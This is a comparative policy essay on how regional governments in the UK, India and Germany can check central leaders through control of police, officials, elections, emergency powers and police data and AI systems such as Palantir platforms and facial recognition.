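For the first time, the first ministers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all want their nations to leave the UK. On 14 September, Swinney, ap Iorwerth and O'Neill signed a memorandum in Cardiff calling on the UK Government to prepare for constitutional change. According to Xinhua's *Party leaders in Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland call for talks* (2026), a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, replied that Burnham was focused on household finances, not constitutional debates or referendums.

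The memorandum is a form of the coordination that regional governments often fail to achieve, but its force is limited. *When Is a First Minister Not a First Minister?* (Nyatanga, 2026) points out that the three signed as party leaders, so it doesn't bind their governments. O'Neill could not have committed hers, because she shares the office equally with Little-Pengelly, a unionist who criticised her for going. *Cardiff pact adds pressure on British Labour gov't* (Zhao and Neild, 2026) adds that recent polls show no majority for leaving the UK in any of the three nations, though Scottish support has stayed near half for much of the time since Brexit.

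Burnham has been friendly to the devolved leaders but less receptive to their requests. He and Swinney both described their talks in late October as constructive (Holyrood, *Andy Burnham and John Swinney hail ‘constructive’ talks about devolution*, 2026). But two weeks earlier, Burnham had proposed moving power from both Westminster and the Scottish Parliament to Scotland's regions (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister makes offer to Holyrood to work together*, 2026). In November he rejected calls for more Welsh powers. Ap Iorwerth responded by offering to lead a "new alliance" for further devolution (Mansfield, *First Minister calls for ‘new alliance’ to press for more powers*, 2026).

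Moving power to Scottish regions could bring government closer to people in Dundee, who may well feel as far from Edinburgh as from London. It could also divide a government that can resist Westminster into several that cannot. Paun and Fright see merit in the idea but argue that Westminster should not impose it, since local government is devolved.

Kaufman, Kelemen and Kolcak expect regions to restrain a national leader only if the regions are strong and the leader's opponents run enough of them. The UK now fully meets the second condition, at least in the three devolved nations. The elections did not make the regions stronger, because the legal powers of the devolved and central governments are the same as they were in April 2026.

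### England

Most of the UK's people live in England, which has no regional parliament to refuse consent. England elects 543 of the 650 members of the House of Commons, and a party needs 326 for a majority. The Conservatives in 2019 and Labour in 2024 each won more than that in England alone. A prime minister can therefore have a Commons majority without winning any seats in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

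England's mayors are its closest equivalent to regional leaders. Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, wants to give them more power. Under a recent Act they can ask for new powers and ministers must give them a clear answer, a right that the devolved governments don't have. But mayors cannot pass laws, and they hold their powers under ordinary statutes. The Mayor of London represents about nine million people, more than live in Scotland and Wales together. If a government abolished that office, as Thatcher abolished the GLC, the Sewel convention would not apply.

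## Who commands the police, officials and election staff

Landau and colleagues expect American state officials to slow a president because the federal government cannot appoint or remove them. In India, by contrast, the central government recruits the officers who lead the state police, and only it can dismiss them. Germany's state governments hire, pay and promote their own police. Scotland and Northern Ireland also have police forces that UK ministers do not run, but about 86% of the UK's local police officers serve in England and Wales.

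| | State, Land or local police | Central police |
|---|---|---|
| India | About 2.1 million (2020) | About 953,000 in six armed police forces (2024) |
| Germany | More than 250,000, with civilian staff | About 55,000 in the Federal Police, with civilian staff |
| United Kingdom | 145,886 officers in England and Wales, 16,402 in Scotland and 6,390 in Northern Ireland (2026) | 5,540 officers in the National Crime Agency (2026) |

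The figure for India's state and territory police is the government's count for January 2020, reported in Eastern Mirror's *5.31 lakh police posts vacant in India, maximum in UP, says government* (2021). It includes the police of Delhi and of Jammu and Kashmir, who answer to the central government. The figure for India's central forces is the total of those listed in PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, which also gives a national rate of 155 police per 100,000 people in January 2024. That rate implies roughly 2.2 million state and territory police, so their number has probably changed little since 2020. The UK figures are from the Home Office's *Police workforce, England and Wales* (2026), the Scottish Government's *Police officer quarterly strength statistics* (2026) and the Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Workforce composition statistics* (2026).

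India's central executive has nearly one police officer for every two state officers. In Germany the ratio is at most about one to five, so a chancellor could not police the country against the wishes of the Länder unless their officers cooperated.

### India: state police under centrally recruited officers

Indian states recruit, pay and promote the constables and junior officers who make up nearly all of their police. The senior posts mostly go to the Indian Police Service, a national corps of roughly 4,500 officers. The central government selects them by examination and assigns each to a state, usually for a whole career. The state government decides their postings, pays their salaries and can suspend them, but it cannot dismiss them. The Indian Administrative Service, which fills the top civilian posts in the states, works the same way.

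From day to day, officers have more to fear from the chief minister than from the national government in Delhi, because a state government can move an officer it dislikes to a dead-end job overnight. In 2006 the Supreme Court tried to limit this by telling states to choose their police chiefs from a shortlist drawn up by the national civil service commission and to keep them in post for at least two years. States have often evaded both rules.

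The centre can also call these officers to Delhi, and under the service rules its decision prevails if the state objects. In December 2020, after a crowd in West Bengal attacked the convoy of the BJP's national president, the centre ordered three police officers responsible for the area to move to central posts. The state refused to release them. In May 2021 the centre summoned the state's most senior civil servant, who retired instead and became an adviser to the chief minister.

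Neither order achieved its purpose, which suggests that a determined state government can protect a few officers. Protecting a whole senior staff would be harder, because an officer with twenty years left to serve knows that the centre will still have power over their career if the state government loses the next election.

India's Central Reserve Police Force, with about 300,000 people, is the main central force for dealing with unrest. Most other central forces guard borders, airports and industrial sites. States usually ask for central forces and have to repay the cost. By October 2022 states and territories owed the centre nearly 500 billion rupees for these deployments, according to PRS Legislative Research. It is less clear when the centre may send forces uninvited. In 1968 it sent them to Kerala to guard central offices during a strike, over the protests of the state's Communist-led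 government.

Indian states have made themselves more dependent on central forces by leaving police posts empty. In January 2023, West Bengal, then one of the central government's most persistent opponents, had filled only 59% of its constable posts, according to figures in Common Cause's *Why Capacity Fails Policing*. A state that short of constables may have to ask the central government for help in any large riot, even if it distrusts that government.

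### When federal investigators need a state's consent

The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's main federal detective agency, needs a state's consent to work there. Most states used to give a general consent that covered all cases. By the end of 2023 ten states, most of them run by the BJP's opponents, had withdrawn it, so the CBI had to seek consent there for each case. Their governments said the centre was using the agency against its rivals. The CBI's defenders replied that state politicians were protecting themselves from corruption cases, which was sometimes plausible too.

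In February 2019, police in Kolkata physically stopped a central agency from questioning their commissioner, Rajeev Kumar, until the Supreme Court intervened. Officers from the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) had gone to his home to question him about a financial fraud. Kumar's police detained several of the officers for a few hours, and Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister, began a sit-in in the street. Two days later the Supreme Court told Kumar to answer the CBI's questions in a neutral city and forbade the CBI to arrest him.

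Withdrawing consent has limited effect because judges can order a CBI investigation without it. The consent rule also does not apply to the Enforcement Directorate, which arrested Soren and Kejriwal, or to the National Investigation Agency, which handles terrorism and other offences against national security. According to PRS Legislative Research, the National Investigation Agency has 1,901 posts, of which 541 were vacant in June 2025. An agency of that size can arrest a state's leaders, but it could not take over the work of the state's police.

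### Germany: Land police and federal law

Each Land's interior minister directs its police. The Federal Police guard borders, railways and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office investigates terrorism and some other serious crime. Federal ministers cannot promote, transfer or dismiss a Land's officers. Federal law sets the basic terms of their employment, but since 2006 each Land has set its own officers' pay.

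Most German police officers are civil servants appointed for life, so their own minister can't easily purge them either. Dismissal normally requires a serious disciplinary offence. An officer who doubts that an order is lawful must object to their superior, and then to the next superior up. If both confirm the order, the officer has to obey unless doing so would violate human dignity or plainly be a crime. This rule gives officers some protection against a lawless minister, though using it is hard for a junior officer with only minutes to decide.

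Top officials have less job security than lower-ranking staff. Ministers can send their most senior civil servants, and in several Länder the heads of police, into temporary retirement without giving a reason. The AfD-led government in Saxony-Anhalt can therefore quickly replace the leaders of parts of the administration, but it will have to work with the officers and clerks that earlier governments hired.

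Federal ministers depend on Land staff outside policing too, since the federation employs only about one in ten of Germany's public employees, even counting its soldiers. If a federal minister thinks a Land is applying a law wrongly and the Land disagrees, the Bundesrat decides whether the Land has broken the law. Either side can then go to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The Länder's separate staff slow the federal government much less in fields where the Länder act on its behalf, because the law obliges them to follow its instructions. When North Rhine-Westphalia's government did not want to license a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the federal environment minister instructed it on how to proceed. In 1990 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a Land must generally follow such an instruction even if it believes the content is unlawful.

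### The UK: chief constables and the plans for a national force

British police forces have a tradition of operational independence, which means a chief constable, not a politician, decides whom to investigate and arrest. Scottish ministers choose the members of the authority that appoints Scotland's chief constable, and they must approve the appointment. In Northern Ireland, a policing board of ten Assembly members and nine appointees chooses the chief constable, with the justice minister's approval. UK ministers have no part in either appointment.

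England and Wales have 43 local police forces. Voters in most areas elect a police and crime commissioner, who hires and can remove the chief constable. The Welsh Government has no control over the four Welsh forces, because policing is not devolved to Wales.

Operational independence has not always protected local control, because when a chief constable and a minister want the same thing, it mostly keeps local politicians out. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, chief constables used a national centre to send thousands of officers to coalfields in other areas. Local police authorities, which then oversaw the forces, could do little about it. One authority objected to the Home Secretary supplying plastic bullets to chief constables without its approval, but the Court of Appeal ruled in 1987 that he could.

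In January 2026 the UK Government published plans to reorganise policing in England and Wales, in Home Office's *From local to national* (2026). Ministers want far fewer forces, and a National Police Service that would eventually absorb counter-terrorism policing and the National Crime Agency. Several of the proposals would shift power to the centre:

- The Home Secretary would regain a power, lost in 2011, to remove a chief constable for serious and persistent failures.
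- Forces would have to comply with national priorities that the Home Secretary sets. At present they must only "have regard" to national requirements.
- A national coordinator could require forces to send officers elsewhere during disorder. The law already lets the Home Secretary order this, but in practice forces have relied on voluntary cooperation.
- Elected mayors, or boards of council leaders where there is no mayor, would replace the police and crime commissioners.

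The government promises that no elected official will direct an operation or interfere in an investigation. It also has good practical reasons for reform. National projects now need the agreement of 86 chief constables and commissioners, which wastes money and delays the response to riots. But Landau and colleagues value this kind of obstacle, because a leader trying to take over the police would have to deal with the same 86 people.

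Rowland, in *A new national police force is the right move*, supports the national force but finds the case for mergers much weaker, and worries that decisions could move too far from local areas. The legal charity JUSTICE, in its *Policing White Paper* (2026), wants safeguards against political control. A power to dismiss chief constables seems the greatest risk, since a chief constable who expects to lose their job may give way to political pressure without receiving any order.

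None of this is law yet. In September Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary, told MPs that officials were still drafting the bill, which must settle the balance of power between her office and the new national commissioner. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *The work of the Home Office* (2026), a review of force boundaries was running late because Burnham's government had asked it to take more account of devolution. Mahmood left open what would happen in Wales. In November she announced about 200 Local Police Commands, roughly matching council areas, as the base of the new system. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) describes specialist services above them and the national force at the top, but gives no final number of regional forces.

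Scotland and Northern Ireland would keep their own forces, though a small force sometimes needs help. In PSNI's *Chief Constable's Accountability Report* (2026), the chief constable thanked 168 colleagues from Great Britain after disorder in Northern Ireland in the first half of 2026.

Civilian officials are less separate from the UK government. Staff of the Scottish and Welsh governments answer to devolved ministers, but they belong to the same civil service as UK government officials, and the prime minister oversees that service. The UK government also has a say in choosing the Scottish Government's most senior official. A prime minister has little day-to-day control over these staff, but the UK Parliament could change their terms of employment by ordinary law. Only Northern Ireland has its own civil service.

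### What changes in an emergency

Emergency powers let a central government command people it does not employ. India's central government can already do this in one state through President's Rule, but the powers described below reach further.

| Country | Power | Who can use it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | National emergency (Article 352). The centre can tell states how to use their executive power on any subject. | The central cabinet, in case of war, external attack or armed rebellion | Lapses after a month without large majorities in both houses. The lower house can end it by a simple majority. |
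| Germany | Disaster in more than one Land (Article 35). The federation can make Länder lend police and can send in the Federal Police and the army. | The full federal cabinet | When the danger has passed, or when the Bundesrat demands it |
| Germany | Threat to the democratic order (Article 91). The federation can take command of Land police. | The federal government, if the Land is unwilling or unable to act | When the danger has passed, or when the Bundesrat demands it |
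| Germany | Armed insurgency (Article 87a). The army can support the police. | The federal government, if the police are not enough | When the Bundestag or the Bundesrat demands it |
| United Kingdom | Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can make regulations with almost the force of an Act. | UK ministers | Lapses within days unless both Houses approve, and after 30 days in any case |

Germany added most of these rules in 1968, after long arguments about whether they would bring back something like Weimar's Article 48. German judges have read them narrowly. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that let the defence minister alone decide to send in the armed forces under Article 35 in urgent cases, because the Basic Law gives that decision to the whole cabinet.

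No federal government has taken command of Land police under Article 91. If one did, it would decide for itself whether the Land was unwilling to act, but it would still have to persuade officers to obey when their careers depend on the Land government. They would probably obey in a real insurrection, though many might hesitate if the emergency looked invented, particularly if their own minister had told them the order was illegal.

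The British Act places fewer limits on the national government. Ministers must normally consult the devolved governments before making regulations that affect those governments, but can skip this if the matter is urgent. The regulations cannot ban strikes, impose conscription or amend the Human Rights Act. The power still appears broad enough to put Police Scotland under a UK minister's direction for a month, after which ministers could make new regulations. Ministers did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, choosing ordinary legislation instead.

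### Who runs elections

India's Election Commission runs national and state elections almost entirely with borrowed staff. About 15 million polling and security staff worked on the 2024 national election. State governments must lend employees on request. While those employees work on an election or a voter roll, they are under the commission's command and discipline.

The commission can also have officials moved during a campaign. In March 2024 it removed West Bengal's police chief, Rajeev Kumar, whom the CBI had tried to question in 2019. It also removed the top home-department officials of six other states, four of them run by the BJP or its allies. The West Bengal government reinstated Kumar in July, after the election.

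This system stops a state government from using its own police and clerks to win an election. It also makes the choice of the three election commissioners very important. In March 2023 the Supreme Court put the Chief Justice on the panel that selects them until Parliament made a law on how to appoint them. That December, Parliament passed a law that replaced the Chief Justice with a cabinet minister. The prime minister and that minister can now outvote the panel's third member, the leader of the opposition.

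German election administration has no comparable central authority. The federal interior ministry appoints a national returning officer, but the Länder appoint the officers below that level. Municipalities compile the voter lists from their registers of residents, and more than 600,000 volunteers staff the polling stations. A national leader would find this system hard to take control of, but it depends on competent local officials. Berlin ran its part of the 2021 national election so badly that voters in 455 of its polling districts had to vote again in 2024.

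In Great Britain, senior council officers usually run elections and keep the voter registers, and the law makes them personally responsible. UK ministers can give registration officers directions only when the independent Electoral Commission recommends it. In Northern Ireland, a UK minister appoints a single Chief Electoral Officer, who runs every election and keeps the register.

### India's revision of the voter rolls

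In June 2025, India's Election Commission ordered a "special intensive revision" of the voter roll in Bihar, about five months before a state election. Everyone on the roll had to return a form, and many also had to show documents. The draft roll that August left out 6.5 million of about 79 million names. The commission said these people had died or moved away, could not be found, or were registered twice. Critics feared many were poor people, migrant workers or Muslims who were entitled to vote. The final roll in September had about 74 million names.

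The Supreme Court let the revision continue but made the commission publish the missing names with reasons. It also told the commission to accept the Aadhaar card, India's most common identity document, in addition to the 11 documents already on its list. These orders probably helped many people get back on the roll before Bihar voted in November. The alliance that included the BJP won so easily that the deletions are unlikely to have decided the result.

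The court upheld the whole exercise on 27 May 2026, more than six months after the election. Its reasoning, as Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise* (2026) describes it, gives the commission a good deal of freedom. The challengers cited a 1995 ruling that people already on the roll are presumed to be citizens, but the judges held that the commission may test this presumption by asking for papers. The challengers also argued that the commission had bypassed the normal rules for deleting a voter, which require notice and a hearing. The judges held that a special revision need not follow the ordinary procedure and that this one had kept the same safeguards "in substance".

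The ruling allows the commission to make a limited inquiry into citizenship when deciding who may vote, but not to determine who is a citizen. When the commission removes someone from the roll as a non-citizen, it must refer the case to the authority that decides citizenship. The judges told that authority to finish the Bihar cases before the next state or local election, whichever comes first, and ordered the commission to restore anyone found to be a citizen. Because citizenship is a national subject, a voter's place on a state's roll may now depend on central officials. If they decide a case late or wrongly, the voter could miss an election.

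Verfassungsblog's *Power Without Oversight* (2026) criticises the ruling for leaving the commission without enough supervision and notes that the revision came shortly before Bihar's election. The timing is a fair objection even if the old rolls needed cleaning, because it left little time to correct mistakes.

Bihar's government, a BJP ally, cooperated. Supreme Court Observer's *Revision of Electoral Rolls in Bihar* (2026) notes that the commission then extended the revision to other states, including West Bengal and Kerala. Their governments objected, but state employees carried it out anyway. West Bengal had already given in to the commission in an earlier dispute. In August 2025 the commission told it to suspend four election officials over alleged false entries on the roll. Banerjee said she would protect them, but the commission summoned the state's top civil servant, and the state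 suspended all four within about two weeks.

### States that refused to carry out the citizenship law

Opposition-run states had more success in 2020, when the centre needed their staff for a different list. The Citizenship Amendment Act of December 2019 made citizenship easier for non-Muslims who had come from Pakistan, Bangladesh or Afghanistan by the end of 2014. Many opponents worried more that it would be combined with a national register of citizens. A register in Assam had just left out 1.9 million people, many of whom lacked old documents. Opponents argued that if the same happened nationally, only non-Muslims could use the Act to regain citizenship. The government denied any such plan and said that the Act took nothing away from Indian citizens.

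As a first step towards a register, the centre planned to update the National Population Register, a list of everyone living in India. Enumerators, mostly teachers and other state employees, were to visit every home between April and September 2020. West Bengal and Kerala stopped work on the update within days of the Act's passage. In January 2020 Kerala became the first state to challenge the Act in the Supreme Court, and the assemblies of Punjab, Rajasthan and West Bengal passed resolutions against it. The centre answered that citizenship was a national subject and that states had no right to refuse, but it did not try to dismiss any of the state governments.

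In February 2020 even the assembly of Bihar, where the BJP shared power with an ally, voted unanimously against a national register of citizens. It also asked the central government to remove new questions from the population register, such as where a person's parents were born. Modi's government probably found this harder to ignore than Kerala's lawsuit, because it could not blame the opposition.

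The centre retreated on the register. In February the home ministry told Parliament that it had not decided to prepare a national register of citizens. In March Amit Shah promised that nobody would have to show documents for the population register or be marked as a doubtful citizen. Later that month the pandemic stopped the count. The states had made it clear that the centre could not rely on their teachers to carry out the count, but it's hard to say how much this contributed to the retreat, because huge street protests were also putting pressure on the government.

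The states' refusal did much less to stop the Act itself. The centre issued the rules for applying it only in March 2024, but that delay can't be attributed to the states, because the centre could have written the rules without them. The rules then bypassed the states. Citizenship applications had normally gone through the district magistrate, who works under the state government. Under the new rules, migrants apply online, a committee headed by a postal official checks their papers, and another committee, headed by the state's census director, who is a central official, decides. State governments can send a representative to these committees, but the committees can proceed without one.

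Banerjee had promised that the Act would not operate in West Bengal. The committee there granted its first citizenship certificates in May 2024, while Kerala's lawsuit was still pending.

The difference lay in how much labour each task needed. A few central officials in each district can process applications from people who come forward, but a national register requires visits to some 300 million homes. The centre does not appear to have started one since. In late 2025, however, teachers and clerks in West Bengal and Kerala went door to door to collect forms for the revision of the voter rolls. Their state governments could not call them back because they answered to the Election Commission for that work.

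## Who controls police data and AI systems

A regional police force can have its own officers and still depend on a database that the central government runs. If central investigators can search a region's records themselves, they need less help from its police. And if those police use a central system every day, the centre can make their work much harder by cutting off their access. Five questions help to show how independent a force really is:

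- Who holds the data? A region that keeps its records on its own servers can make central agencies ask for them.
- Who may search it? The location of the servers matters little if central officers can log in whenever they like.
- Who sets the rules? They decide what counts as a good enough reason for a search.
- Who pays? The government that pays can usually choose the supplier and attach conditions.
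- Who can switch it off? It may be the region, the centre or the company that supplies the software.

### Germany: platforms that the Länder bought

German police keep their records in many separate systems. BDK (2026), the detectives' union, argues that investigators have information but cannot analyse it together. Several Länder have dealt with this by buying Gotham, a platform from the US company Palantir. It links entries about the same person, phone, car or place across databases that an officer would otherwise search one by one. DW reported that police in Hesse arrested a suspected cash-machine bomber after the software showed that one car had been near several crime scenes. About 2,000 officers there had access to the software by early 2023.

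| Land | System | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | hessenDATA (Palantir) | In use. The licence is due to end in 2027. |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Palantir, then Lens (Celonis) | Changing supplier |
| Bavaria | VeRA (Palantir) | In use. The contract runs to April 2027, with up to four one-year extensions. |
| Baden-Württemberg | Palantir | Due to be ready by the end of 2026 |

The date for Hesse comes from n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Baden-Württemberg is looking at alternatives before its system starts, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Warum Baden-Württemberg zunächst weiter an Palantir festhält*.

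Each of these Länder holds its own data and picks its own supplier, and federal officers have no general right to log in. A Land can also change supplier, as North Rhine-Westphalia did in November 2026. Its interior minister, Herbert Reul, had called it "crazy" to give up the technology but wanted a European supplier, according to *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software* (Schalamon, 2026). He then chose Celonis, a Munich company, which his ministry said was also cheaper. *Palantir greift NRW-Entscheidung für Celonis an* (Schmalenberg) reports that Palantir criticised the decision and warned of security risks. Palantir had just lost the contract and so had a commercial interest in giving this warning, though it may be right.

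Bavaria also wants to become less dependent on Palantir but says it cannot do without VeRA until a German or European replacement exists, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. A Land that keeps the federal government out of its data can therefore still become dependent on a supplier. VeRA searches tens of millions of entries within seconds, including entries about witnesses. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies.

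### The 2023 ruling and its limits

On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) struck down Hamburg's law on automated data analysis by police and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own. Hamburg had not yet used its law, but police in Hesse were using theirs thousands of times a year. According to the court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), both laws put almost no limit on the data police could analyse or the methods they could use. Officers could profile a person or a whole group "with just one click", and the software might lead them to suspect an innocent person whose name appeared in an old file.

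The judges tied the reasons police need for an analysis to how intrusive it is:

- Police may use far-reaching analysis only to protect something as important as life or liberty, and only when specific facts point to a danger.
- If a law narrows the data and the methods, police may use the analysis for less serious threats or on weaker signs of danger.
- If the software finds no more than officers could realistically find by hand, only more quickly, the ordinary rules on reusing police data may be enough.

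The court did not ban automated analysis. It accepted that the software can reveal threats that police would otherwise miss, and it left parliaments considerable choice. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, think that lawmakers have made surprisingly little use of the judges' suggestions for making analysis less intrusive. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to an earlier step, in which police merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool. He considers the current laws unconstitutional because they set no time limits for storage.

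Hesse's rewritten law has led to another case. The law professor Tobias Singelnstein, who represents the people bringing it, attacks several of the conditions under which police may run an analysis. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, sent the Federal Constitutional Court its own assessment, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026), which discusses vague legal wording, the difficulty of auditing the software and avoidable dependence on suppliers.

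The 2023 ruling protects individuals rather than the Länder, so a federal law that met its standards could still let federal police analyse records that Land officers had collected.

### The federal plans of 2025–26

The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) runs an information network that German police forces share. The Länder enter records so that, for example, a patrol in Munich can find out that police in Hamburg want the driver it has just stopped. The BKA can already look up and compare these entries. The federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill that Chancellor Merz sent to the Bundesrat in May, would also let the BKA merge them with case files, phone records and seized evidence, and search the combined data for unknown connections.

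The bill would widen central access to Land data by letting the BKA connect people across all sixteen Länder without asking any of the Länder. The BKA would need facts indicating that a serious crime had been committed or was expected. Its president, or any BKA official qualified to be a judge, could order the analysis without a judge's approval. The BKA could use only data that it may already access, so the bill would not give it access to Bavaria's VeRA or Hesse's hessenDATA.

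| | Land platforms | Planned BKA analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The Land's police | The BKA, in its own files and the shared network |
| Who may search it? | Trained officers of that Land | Trained BKA staff |
| Who sets the rules? | The Land parliament for preventing crime, the federal one for prosecuting it | The federal parliament |
| Who pays? | The Land | The federation and the Länder, for the shared technology |
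| Who can switch it off? | The Land, or in practice the supplier | The federal government, but no single Land |

The federation and the Länder are building the technology together in a programme called P20. The federal share is €40.7 million for setup in 2027 and 2028, plus annual running costs that rise from €20.7 million to €27 million by 2030. If the Länder move more records onto the common platform, the BKA will probably be able to access more of them, depending on the access rules.

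The German government put everything that needs the Bundesrat's consent into a separate bill on international terrorism, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), a computer scientists' association, noted the same split in the 2025 drafts. The split deprived the Länder of a veto over the main bill, but they gave no sign of wanting one. On 12 June the Bundesrat (2026) decided to raise no objections to the main bill, though it asked for changes to its copy of the terrorism bill. Land interior ministers have good reason to support the plans, since the BKA would mostly analyse data for cases that their own police are working on.

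The Bundestag first debated the plans on 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026). On 20 October, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described the powers as planned. The bill does not name a product. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt has spoken in favour of buying Palantir's software for the federal forces, according to AfD members in questions answered in the Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Einsatz der Software der Firma Palantir bei der Bundespolizei* (2026).

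Another bill would affect the Länder's own platforms. Land police follow federal law when they investigate past crimes, so the bill's rules on analysis would also apply to hessenDATA and VeRA. In its draft, BMJV (2026), the justice ministry expected Länder with such software to adapt it to these rules. The Länder were less passive on this bill, and two Bundesrat committees recommended amendments in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026). Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the bill for its low thresholds and for not requiring a judge's order.

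The federation has gone further with its own police by allowing live facial recognition in a new Federal Police Act, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported in July. After a problem with the July vote, the Bundestag passed the Act with the required majority in September and the Bundesrat agreed to it, according to *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*. The Federal Police can use the technology at railway stations and airports without help from Land officers.

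### India: national networks and state cameras

India's central government has much wider access to state police records than Germany's does. India's national crime-records network, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS), connects more than 17,000 police stations. When someone reports a serious crime, an officer enters the report in the state's system, and the state's data centre sends a copy to the National Crime Records Bureau, an agency of the central home ministry. A state that has withdrawn its consent to investigations by the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) still supplies the central government with its crime reports. The state could stop sending new reports, but its officers would probably lose access to other states' records, and the central government would keep the copies it already has.

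A 2022 law added biometric data to this arrangement. Police can take fingerprints, photographs and iris scans from people they arrest, and the bureau can keep them for 75 years.

NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, lets officers search data held mostly by other organisations. It covers about 20 kinds of records, including bank, tax, phone, immigration and air travel records, and can also search the crime reports in CCTNS. At first only central agencies could use NATGRID, but the home ministry has since given senior state police officers access. Indian press reports said it received about 45,000 requests a month in late 2025. NATGRID has no statute of its own, and India's freedom-of-information law does not cover it.

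The same reports said that the home ministry had linked NATGRID to the National Population Register, which covers about 1.19 billion residents. West Bengal and Kerala stopped updating the register in December 2019. This kept new information out of it, but the states could not remove the names that state employees had collected years earlier.

In India, police use of facial recognition began mostly in the states. Telangana, Tamil Nadu, Uttar Pradesh and others bought systems that compare a photograph with the state's own police pictures. Few states have a law specifically governing these systems. In 2021 police in Hyderabad stopped an activist, S. Q. Masood, and photographed him against his wishes. He challenged the state's system in the Telangana High Court because no law authorised it. The central government is also involved, having paid 60% of the cost of a camera programme in several large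 cities. The crime-records bureau put a national facial-recognition system out to tender in 2019, but it was still at the planning stage several years later.

Police can also use a central system to get posts taken down. The home ministry opened the Sahyog portal in October 2024 so that authorised central and state officers could notify online platforms of unlawful posts. A platform that leaves such a post up risks losing its legal protection from liability for its users' content. The ministry sent about 130 notices in the portal's first six months.

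X, formerly Twitter, sued in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that the portal avoided the safeguards in another section of the same law. Under that section, only the central government can block content, for listed reasons and after a committee has reviewed the case. The government answered that harmful material spreads too fast for that procedure. The court rejected X's case in September 2025, and X appealed. The next month the government allowed only more senior officers to issue notices and required them to give reasons, but in February 2026 it cut the time platforms have to remove a post from 36 hours to three. Because ignoring a notice could make a platform liable, few will study one carefully in that time.

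| | CCTNS | NATGRID | State facial recognition | Sahyog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | States, with a central copy | Mostly the bodies that collected it | State police | The home ministry holds the notices |
| Who may use it? | State and central police | Central agencies and senior state officers | State police | Authorised central and state officers |
| Who sets the rules? | Mainly the centre | The centre | Mostly the state police | The centre |
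| Who pays? | The centre for setting it up, the states for much of the running | The centre | States, with some central grants | The centre |
| Who can switch it off? | The centre, for the national copy | The centre | The state | The centre |

Sahyog gives state governments a power they lacked under the older blocking procedure, and an opposition-run state can use it against its own critics. But much of the public platform an opposition party gains by governing a state is now online, and the centre can request the removal of a chief minister's video without going through the state government.

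### The UK: one database and two sets of rules

UK police forces share the Police National Database, which the Home Office runs and mostly pays for. An officer can upload a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software compares it with millions of photographs of people police have arrested. It returns a list of possible matches for the officer to check. According to the Home Office, forces run more than 25,000 of these searches a month.

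A fault in such a system affects every force at once. Tests published in December 2025 found that at one setting the software wrongly suggested a match for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Police chiefs had earlier chosen a stricter setting because of this bias, then dropped it when forces complained of getting fewer leads. The Home Office has bought a replacement. In January 2021, faulty Home Office code also deleted more than 200,000 offence records from an older shared system, the Police National Computer. No local force could have prevented the deletion, and engineers needed months to restore the records.

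Live facial recognition is still mostly under local control. A camera, usually on a van, compares the faces of people walking past with a watchlist drawn up by the police force, and deletes those that do not match. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about three million faces in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts.

The police white paper of January 2026 would give central government a much larger role. The government promised to increase the number of facial recognition vans from ten to 50, for use by every force in England and Wales, and to spend £115 million over three years on a national centre that would test AI tools and distribute them to forces. The planned National Police Service would take over national technology. Ministers have also consulted on a new law for facial recognition, because forces now rely on a mixture of common law, data protection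 rules and professional guidance.

| | Police National Database | Live facial recognition vans | Planned national AI centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The Home Office, for the forces | The force, for its watchlist | Not yet clear |
| Who may search it? | All UK forces and some national agencies | The force | Forces, using approved tools |
| Who sets the rules? | Police chiefs and the Home Office | The force, within national guidance | UK ministers and national police bodies |
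| Who pays? | Mostly the Home Office | The Home Office and forces | The Home Office |
| Who can switch it off? | The Home Office | The force, for its own use | The Home Office |

Scotland has separate rules. The Scottish Parliament created a biometrics commissioner in 2020, and since 2022 Police Scotland has had to follow the commissioner's statutory code on photographs, fingerprints and DNA. A parliamentary committee found no good case for live facial recognition in 2020, and Police Scotland had not used it by the start of 2026.

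However, Police Scotland also searches the Police National Database and supplies it with photographs. The Scottish code governs what Scottish officers upload and how they search, but not how English officers search the same photographs. Scottish ministers also did not choose the software that produced the biased matches. Scotland can keep cameras off its streets more easily than it can control photographs it has already uploaded to the shared database.

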